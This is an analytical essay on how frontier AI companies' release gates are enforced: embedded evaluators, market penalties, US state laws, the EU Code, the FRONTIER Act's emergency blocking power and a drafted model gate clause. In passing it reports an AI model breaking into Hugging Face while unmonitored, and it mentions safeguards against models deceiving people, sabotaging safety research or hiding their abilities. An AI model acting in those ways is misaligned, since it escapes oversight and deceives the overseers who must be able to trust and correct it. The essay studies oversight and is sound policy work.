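An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's, and can follow a model through training and talk to the people building it, whereas a reviewer who reads a finished report sees what the company chose to write down. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this approach with the example of the Hugging Face break-in, which arose long before the model involved was ready for release, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and habits, which nobody can assess by testing a model alone. The Hugging Face example is a good one, although Apollo Research had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

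Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October 2026. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six evaluators received company equipment and a place to work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, though Anthropic can require them to remove sensitive information.

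Anthropic exercised its right to redact in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. The evaluators could still freely state their main conclusions about risk, and METR could disclose that the redactions existed and describe in general terms what they covered. Anthropic had redacted nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

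The difference makes sense because those reviewers had seen only a report, while the embedded team had seen the company's confidential information. With deeper access, evaluators can make better-informed judgements, but the public has to rely on those judgements more. METR added that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusion.

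Ajeya Cotra, who contributed to METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, had warned about this in September. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If they publish only a verdict, outsiders can't distinguish a tough evaluator from a friendly one, and a company can get away with choosing the friendly one. Other developers also can't learn from a verdict alone which safety methods work.

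OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run.

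Apollo Research will have six assessors at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove information because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable, and they can explain how a redaction affects their conclusions. They can publish what they learn in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal. This is a useful safeguard, but an employee who wanted to reveal a breach would still need to point the assessors to a document or a log.

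This work also needs funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. Anthropic admits that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture sells help with deploying AI, so even without equity it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers. METR is a nonprofit, but it receives model access and free usage from AI companies. A common fund that paid evaluators regardless of their findings would reduce the problem, provided no single developer could withdraw its share after a bad report.

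Embedded evaluators probably improve the chance of someone noticing a breach more than any other private mechanism, but they don't decide on releases. Anthropic writes that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility", which keeps accountability clear and leaves the decision with the company.

### What makes exposure expensive

Staff have influence because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers. Amodei writes that many candidates chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. This is his account of his own recruits, but the incentive is plausible, since losing a few leading researchers could set a project back by months.

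Resignations have been less effective as a penalty. OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, in mid-2024, and senior safety researchers left. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that these events triggered no accountability mechanism. People who resign on principle also leave the company with fewer employees who would report the next breach.

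It's unclear whether customers would punish a breach. Most buy a model for what it can do, and some would be glad to get it early. A bank or hospital has more reason to worry about a supplier that ignores its own safety rules, and could negotiate a contract that requires the supplier to follow its framework and lets the customer leave if it doesn't. If such customers provided a tenth of the hypothetical firm's revenue, their departure could cost it up to $5 billion a year.

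Investors could react fastest. Although Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its pause, they might not fall after a breach. Investors might see an early release as good for sales, unless they expected lawsuits or new regulation.

All three groups would react more strongly to a clear breach than to a disputed one. This is why Williams and Freund regret the end of Anthropic's promise to pause, even though they doubted the company would have kept it. Deploying a model despite the promise would have drawn heavy public scrutiny. They expect a milder reaction if Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead anyway. Dropping the promise made Anthropic more candid about what it would do, but it also lowered *B*.

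A company could deliberately raise *B* by, for example, placing $3 billion with an independent trustee and agreeing to forfeit it if a named evaluator certified a breach. In the six-week example, that would deter a breach even if the chance of exposure were only 10%. It would work only if the condition were clear enough for the evaluator to certify and the company couldn't take the money back before a difficult release. The courts would have to enforce the contract, so the arrangement would still depend on a public body, though not on an AI regulator.

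### Agreements to hold together

Companies can also make a gate easier to keep by reducing *H*. If the hypothetical firm's rivals held their models back too, its customers would have fewer alternatives. If 1% of its revenue in the six weeks then depended on the release, instead of 5%, the gain from a breach would fall to about $58 million. At a 10% chance of exposure, a penalty of $580 million would deter the breach.

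The companies would also need a way to check on one another. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator in that position could confirm that two companies were keeping an agreement without passing either one's secrets to the other. Both companies would have to give it enough access and let it publish its conclusion.

Antitrust law may be a bigger obstacle. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

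An allegation is weak evidence of how a court would rule. But the plaintiffs based their case on public statements, and a signed agreement to withhold products would be much stronger evidence. Even a weak case costs money and makes executives careful about what they discuss. Companies probably run less risk if each one publishes its own gate and decides alone whether to follow the others, though any of them can then drop out more easily.

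Eleven days after the suit, six companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Its four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each layer applies within a single company, and none commits the companies to hold models back together. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reduced the terms to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". This slightly understates the audits' role, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both since linked their work with outside evaluators to the accord.

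### The case for self-governance

Companies can act quickly. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra before it was sure how dangerous the model was. A regulator would first have had to learn of the problem, obtain the evidence and find a legal power that applied. Companies also have the best evidence, since they hold the training records, the unreleased models and the logs of how staff use them. Much of what the evaluators learned at Anthropic was too sensitive to publish, so a public body without similar access would have had to judge with less information.

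The strongest evidence for internal enforcement is that companies have held models back when no law required it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Rost, a critic of the present system, accepts that the leading companies have invested more in safety than any law required.

Good practice can also spread voluntarily, in what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Embedded evaluation is a fair test of that idea. Anthropic committed first, Altman promised within weeks to do the same, and OpenAI had signed agreements about two months later. If Mowshowitz is right about the access, though, the practice weakened as it spread. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. A company that relies on its example to influence others therefore has a reason not to hold back for long.

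### When companies judge themselves

In April 2026, Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six requirements drawn from political theory. The companies' voluntary commitments did worst, failing on four requirements. The table compares them with the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI.

| Requirement | What it asks | Company commitments | Medical devices |
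|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do the people affected get reasons they could reasonably accept? | Failing | Adequate |
| Accountability | Can an independent body get information, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Failing | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the system? | Strained | Strong |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected contest decisions? | Failing | Adequate |
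| Subsidiarity | Does each decision sit at the level that can best handle it? | Strained | Adequate |
| Institutional resilience | Does oversight survive if one part of it fails? | Failing | Strained |

Rost mainly objects that companies define safety, test their models against that definition and interpret the results. When Anthropic weakened its policy in May 2025, for instance, no outside body could demand a justification or impose a penalty.

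These ratings are the judgement of one person, Rost, who also developed the framework and asks other analysts to repeat the ratings. The study can't show whether the commitments score badly because they are voluntary or because the AI systems they cover are so capable. Rost also wrote that the companies reported on themselves with no external verification, but this overlooked METR's early reviews and is no longer true of Anthropic.

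Embedded evaluators improve accountability only in part. They give outsiders more information, and their published reports put some pressure on a company to explain itself. But they can't impose consequences, and others outside the company can do so only by leaving, selling shares or complaining in public.

Evaluators also can't do much about a standard that the company wrote too loosely. Cotra finds that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. An evaluator who could read every file at OpenAI might well notice that a model is dangerous, but still couldn't show that releasing it broke the gate, because OpenAI decides whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. When the standard is this loose, *p* stays close to zero however many evaluators the company lets in.

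## What law adds to a company's own gate

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead people about whether they have done so. A developer that breaks its own framework therefore also breaks the law. New York will impose similar duties from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028.

An adherence duty legally requires a company to follow its own framework, but the company still chooses what to promise. Under that duty, releasing a model above some threshold is illegal only if the framework forbids it. A legal standard for release forbids releasing a model that is too dangerous, whatever the company wrote in its framework. A power to block lets an official stop a particular model, if necessary before anyone has proved in court that it is dangerous.

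### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) places its main duties on developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before (Goodwin, 2025).

These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, and the review of both before they deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and never requires a company to hold one back. A company could apparently comply by describing a review in which the chief executive looks at the evidence and decides. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this "a very light-touch approach".

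SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so use by the company's own staff doesn't count. But the company's framework has to cover internal use, and a company that publishes an internal gate and then ignores it breaks the law. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

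A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith. A company therefore doesn't break this rule if its executives reasonably misread the framework and say in good faith that the company followed it. The company could still be liable for breaching the framework.

The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks from being punished for reporting a violation to the Attorney General. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them in the same way without the report.

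SB 53 does little to stop a company from changing an inconvenient rule. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The act doesn't require earlier notice, so a company could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day, and explain the change almost a month later.

### New York's abandoned ban

New York nearly had a legal standard for release. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have banned deploying frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). An earlier State Senate draft defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. That draft also counted a company's own use of a model as deployment,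 except for training, testing and legal compliance, so the ban would have covered much internal use.

A company could not have avoided this ban by writing a weaker framework. "Unreasonable" is vague, but courts have long decided whether risks were unreasonable in negligence cases. The ban's main weakness was that a company would have judged the risk itself before release, and a court would probably have reviewed that judgement only afterwards.

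Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) then replaced the original text with a version that is much closer to California's law and omits the ban. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

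The new act is a little stricter than California's about wording, because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the act. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. This is a legal condition for release, but the statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so a company can meet the condition even if its model is very dangerous.

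### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act follows California's text closely but adds a yearly independent audit. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

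Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so it cannot keep a bad result to itself.

Auditors will report whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties and describe any material deviations. They should be able to catch a skipped test or a missing signature. They don't have to decide whether a model was safe to release. They may also examine a release decision many months after customers got the model.

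### The EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to requiring a gate. According to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign it commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk, determining whether each model meets them, and deciding on that basis whether to go on developing the model, put it on the market or use it. A signatory is therefore meant to proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, even when the model is for internal use only.

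Unlike under the state laws, a signatory can't leave this rule out of its framework. But it still sets the criteria and judges its own model against them. The Code is also optional. A company may use some other way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

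The Commission's enforcement powers over these models, which include recalls, began on 2 August 2026. The models don't need approval before release, so the Commission is more likely to remove one from the market than to block its launch.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | The same, with a framework "in detail" | The same as California | Signatories commit to a framework and to proceeding only if risk is acceptable |
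| Internal use | In the framework; regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | In the framework; regular summaries to the new office | In the framework; regular summaries to the state's emergency agency | Covered by the decision on whether to proceed |
| Yearly compliance audit by outsiders | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
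| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration on 1 January 2027; framework and audits on 1 January 2028 | Rules on 2 August 2025; enforcement on 2 August 2026, or a year later for older models |

The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. California's maximum fine for one violation would be a third of 1% of the about $290 million that the hypothetical firm gained by breaking a six-week hold. The EU's maximum for the same firm would be $1.5 billion, which would deter the breach if the firm had at least a 19% chance of paying it in full.

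The state laws may deter companies more than the fines alone would. An attorney general can legally compel a company to hand over documents that a journalist or customer would never see, and the company would find an official finding much harder to dismiss than a critic's accusation. The reaction of investors and customers might then cost the company more than any fine the state could impose.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

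A complaint about OpenAI showed how hard it can be to prove a breach. In February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called it OpenAI's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but took precautions, including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

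The framework also required safeguards against the model going rogue, such as by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, and therefore SB 53, about five weeks after the law took effect.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyberattack ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it did not think this model had. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

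When Fortune reported this on 10 February, the claim was still an allegation by a private group, The Midas Project. The group couldn't sue under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can. To win, the Attorney General would have to show that the framework required the safeguards for this model and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

The ambiguity would help OpenAI with the first point, since a court may hesitate to punish a company for following a reasonable reading of an unclear rule. But it also means the gate had already failed an important test, because outsiders could not have known which reading OpenAI would apply until it published its clarification with the model's release. OpenAI may have intended the narrower reading all along. Its internal records could settle that, and the Attorney General is better placed to obtain them than a watchdog group.

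### Why an adherence duty rewards vague promises

An adherence duty exposes companies to penalties for breaking their promises, and a company can reduce that risk by promising less or by making its promises harder to check. For example, the Midas Project would have had no complaint if OpenAI's framework had never mentioned safeguards against rogue behaviour.

Suppose a framework contains 50 precise promises, and the company has an independent 2% chance of breaking each one in a given year, perhaps by finishing a test late. The chance of at least one breach is:

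1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If the company's lawyers loosen the wording of every promise until each has a 0.1% chance of a provable breach, the chance of at least one provable breach falls to about 5%. The looser wording doesn't make the company's models any safer, and it may make them more dangerous because staff no longer have clear rules to follow.

Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Under SB 53, a similar lapse could count as a violation even if it did no harm. But a company that promised only to test its models "regularly" could be months late without clearly breaking the law.

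It's unclear how much this incentive has already changed what companies write. Stelling and colleagues found vague wording throughout the industry in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law didn't create the problem. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause eight weeks after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons, which are plausible.

OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is in its *Preparedness Framework*, but it wrote the looser *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. A company might put its firmer promises in one document and argue that its legal duty to follow its framework applies only to the other, which it wrote for the regulator. A court might well reject this argument, since SB 53 defines a framework as any "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk.

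### Making vagueness less attractive

The simplest remedy is to require wording that an outsider can check. The early New York draft required companies to write rules detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the companies had followed them. A legislature could add that requirement to any of the three state laws. On its own, though, it would allow precise but very weak promises, such as a promise to run one easy test.

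A regulator could deal with weak promises by setting minimum requirements. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require a Commerce Department official to issue such requirements within 180 days and review them every year. Companies might do only the minimum, but many of their current promises are so loose that even a modest minimum would be an improvement.

A legislature could also direct courts to resolve unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. Under this rule, the Midas Project's reading would have prevailed in the GPT-5.3-Codex case if the court had found it reasonable. A company could avoid this outcome by publishing its interpretation before it tests the model. Frameworks would probably become longer, but readers would know what they meant.

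Auditors could help by listing every promise they found too vague to check. Illinois could add this to its audits at little cost. To avoid discouraging precise promises, a state could also waive the fine when a company promptly reports a minor lapse that did not increase the risk.

Another Illinois bill would make the incentive worse. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company could meet the protocol requirement with an undemanding one, and would then have less to fear from a lawsuit if a careless release killed people.

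### Consumer protection, investors and the November lawsuit

Laws that have nothing to do with AI can also penalize a company for breaking a promise. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Because the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, it could pursue a company that advertises a gate and secretly ignores it, even in a state with no AI law. However, a subpoena is only a request for evidence and doesn't show that either company deceived anyone.

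Securities law protects people who buy shares. If a company falsely told investors that it never released models before they passed its gate, shareholders could sue if the share price fell when the truth came out. Even a small fall can cost them billions, so the damages could be far larger than any state fine. But the company can protect itself by honestly warning investors that it may change or abandon its policy, and such a warning does nothing for people the model would harm.

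Both routes have the same weakness as an adherence duty, because it is hard to prove that a vague statement was false. A lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026 avoids that problem by relying on California's laws against unfair business practices rather than on companies' promises. Public Citizen and other nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

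The nonprofits are asking for much more than a no-deploy gate, and a judge may be reluctant to halt a whole industry under a general business law. The nonprofits also cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If that argument succeeds, executives will have a reason to stop warning the public, just as an adherence duty gives them a reason to stop making precise promises.

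### What the federal government did in 2026

No general federal law governs the release of AI models, but the federal government influenced several releases in 2026. At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order asking some AI companies to give the government 30 days to review their frontier models before release, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

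On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's title suggests that companies may now feel they need the government's permission, even though no law requires it.

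These actions show that a government can hold back a model within days, without a new statute. They are a poor substitute for a gate, because export controls exist to keep technology from foreign buyers, and a company can't plan for a safety standard it hasn't seen. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether it treated companies equally or what a model had to do to pass.

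The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September adds little legal force. But if a company falsely told customers that it was complying, the FTC might be able to treat that as deception.

### The FRONTIER Act's power to block

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed proposal for letting the government block a model. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The danger must be present or impending and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

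An order would work as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after at most 45 days. To keep the model on hold, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings before then.
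4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the model stays on hold unless the court decides otherwise.

A company could therefore have to hold a model for up to 135 days before the secretary needed to renew the order. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by slightly changing and renaming the model.

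The bill also contains an adherence duty, which would be much easier to enforce than the states' duties. Each day of violation would carry a separate fine of up to $1 million. Six weeks of violation would cost the hypothetical firm up to $42 million, well below its gain of $290 million. But the Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction forcing the company to obey its own gate. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $420 million over six weeks, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

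The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Embedded evaluators now lack an official who can act on what they find, and this would give them one.

Anthropic circulated a more limited proposal, which became public in October. It would let the government block a model only after persuading a court that the risk was imminent and catastrophic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The court requirement would protect companies better against a mistaken or malicious order, but customers could be using the model during the court case. In November, Amodei called for legislation that would include government power to block risky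 training.

### Objections to a power to block

Some critics fear that an administration could use the power against companies it dislikes. The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to a political appointee. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims. A six-week hold can badly damage a company even if the government later drops the case. The bill limits the danger by requiring the secretary to notify Congress within three days and publish any final order.

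The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An action like the June withdrawal would be unenforceable if officials took it mainly for that reason. The government can already stop a model by less transparent means, so the bill might leave companies better protected than they are now.

Critics also object that such rules favour leading companies. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. An expert made a similar point to Fortune (2026) in August, when OpenAI argued that SB 53 should go further after lobbying against it. This concern applies more to audits and paperwork than to emergency orders, which affect a company only if its model is dangerous enough to receive one. The FRONTIER Act also limits its continuous assessments to developers with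 over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Many supporters of stricter rules object instead that the federal bill would replace state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets of this provision. The Institute for Law & AI opposed an earlier draft of the wider federal package, but thought a similar bill with narrower limits on the states and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

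The FRONTIER Act also puts the burden of proof on the government. When tests are ambiguous, the secretary may be unable to show that a catastrophe is impending, in which case the company can go ahead. That is a reasonable limit on an emergency power, but it means the power can't replace a gate that holds a model back until the developer shows it is safe.

Finally, the secretary might learn of the danger too late. The bill requires companies to publish their risk assessments but lets them wait until launch day. The largest developers must hire a verification organisation, which should give earlier warning, but smaller developers don't have to. If a smaller developer published a dangerous model's weights, a later emergency order couldn't bring them back. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring companies to send their assessments to the government 30 days before release, which would turn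 the review that the executive order now requests into a legal duty.

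## Writing a gate that binds: a model clause and a test of it

A company can write a better gate without waiting for a law. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) argues that a developer's promise that it "may pause development if necessary" is not enough. Its sample rule, written for regulators, specifies the action in advance. At a given level of risk, the developer must apply safeguards that bring the real-world risk down to medium, and it must not deploy the model if it has no safeguards that work. The rule is firm, but it leaves open who decides, what counts as evidence and what happens when the company changes the rule.

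The clause below is an original draft meant to settle those points. No company has adopted it. It relies on a safety officer inside the company, a safety committee of non-executive directors, and an outside evaluator that has staff inside the company but owns no shares in it. The technical detail is in two annexes. Schedule A lists the tests and the warning scores that close the gate, and Schedule B sets the limits a model must meet to open it.

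### The clause

> **1. Coverage.** This clause applies to every model the company trains or modifies. It covers use by staff and automated systems outside a named test group, release to selected organisations, general release, and publication of weights. The company runs the Schedule A tests on every model. If a model reaches a warning score, each of these uses and releases needs its own approval.

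Staff can't exempt a model from testing by assuming it is harmless. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The drawback of this rule is that the company has to test many models that turn out to be harmless.

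> **2. Trigger.** The gate closes when a model reaches a warning score in Schedule A. It also closes when the safety officer or the evaluator states in writing that the model may be able to cause severe harm in a way that Schedule A does not list. The company publishes the warning scores before it starts training the model.

Publishing the scores early prevents the company from deciding what a result means after seeing it. The written statement is for dangers that nobody foresaw. Stelling and colleagues scored most companies near zero on commitments to look for such dangers. Some alarms will be false, including a few from an officer or evaluator who is wrong.

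> **3. Default.** While the gate is closed, nobody may start or widen a covered use. The gate stays closed if a required test is missing or unfinished, or if its result is unclear. A result is unclear if its 95% range extends beyond the limit in Schedule B.

The 95% range is roughly the set of true values that fit the result. This clause puts the burden of proof on the company, so a small or careless test can't lead to a release. Some safe models will have to wait, perhaps for months if good tests don't exist yet.

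> **4. Evidence.** To open the gate, the company must show either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the safeguards meet the limits in Schedule B. Evidence in the model's favour counts only if the company completes it at least seven days before the decision, but evidence of danger counts until release.

The cut-off gives reviewers a week to read the evidence and stops anyone from justifying a launch with a last-minute test. Anthropic introduced a cut-off for its Risk Reports in July 2026, partly so that staff would not have to add late developments at short notice. Those reports describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. The cut-off in the model clause delays every contested release by at least a week.

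> **5. Decision.** The chief executive and the safety officer each record a judgement before seeing the other's. The gate opens only if both approve. If the model reaches a score marked "high" in Schedule A, the safety committee must also consent before release. Silence counts as refusal. Only the committee may dismiss the safety officer or change the officer's pay.

A chief executive can't release a dangerous model alone, or bypass a refusal by replacing the officer. But an overcautious officer can delay a good product, and directors have to be available at short notice.

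> **6. Override.** The safety committee may, by unanimous vote, release a model that has not met Schedule B, but only if (a) attackers can already get the same help from another model whose published weights nobody can recall, or (b) a named group of defenders needs the model to stop an attack under way. Under (b), only that group receives the model. The evaluator must confirm the facts. Before the release, the company must publish its reason and the reviewers' first recommendation. The committee must renew the override every 30 days.

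Lost revenue and a rival's launch are not valid grounds. The evaluator has a role because, as Williams and Freund point out, an escape clause tempts a company to argue that its model adds little risk even when it adds a lot. OpenAI allows itself more leeway. Its advisory group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges the safeguards for any release, so a careless rival could influence the decision even if OpenAI never invoked its competitor clause or made the public acknowledgement that the clause requires. A company that gives up this leeway may lose customers to a rival whose model is just as dangerous.

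> **7. Trying again.** After a refusal, the company may apply again only if it has changed the model or a safeguard, or has completed a missing test. It repeats any failed test and adds one that the developers have not seen. The gate closes again if a safeguard stops working or new evidence indicates that the model is over a limit.

Executives can't keep asking until the reviewers give in, and engineers gain less by training a model to pass the one test it failed. But the company has to pay for a second round of tests, and customers may lose a model they rely on.

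> **8. Notice.** The safety officer tells the evaluator within one day of the gate closing, anyone requesting an override or the company reaching a decision. On the day of a refusal, the company publishes the test, the score and the score the model needed. The evaluator may publish its own account without the company's approval, but must leave out details that would help an attacker.

This makes it much harder to hide a breach or a close decision. Suitable evaluators already exist, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. But competitors will learn something about unreleased models, and the public may worry about a danger that turns out not to exist.

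> **9. Amendments.** An amendment that weakens this clause or its schedules does not apply to a model already under test until 90 days after the company publishes the amendment and the reasons for it. A modified version counts as the same model. Stricter amendments apply immediately. If the evaluator agrees that a test is broken, the company may immediately replace it with one that is at least as demanding. This provision also applies to changes to itself.

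Because of the fixed wait, the company can't rewrite the rule to suit a product that is nearly ready for sale. Anthropic recognises a similar temptation with its safety roadmap, and promises to "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. A fixed wait is easier to check than a promise to strive, but it can also keep a bad rule in force for longer.

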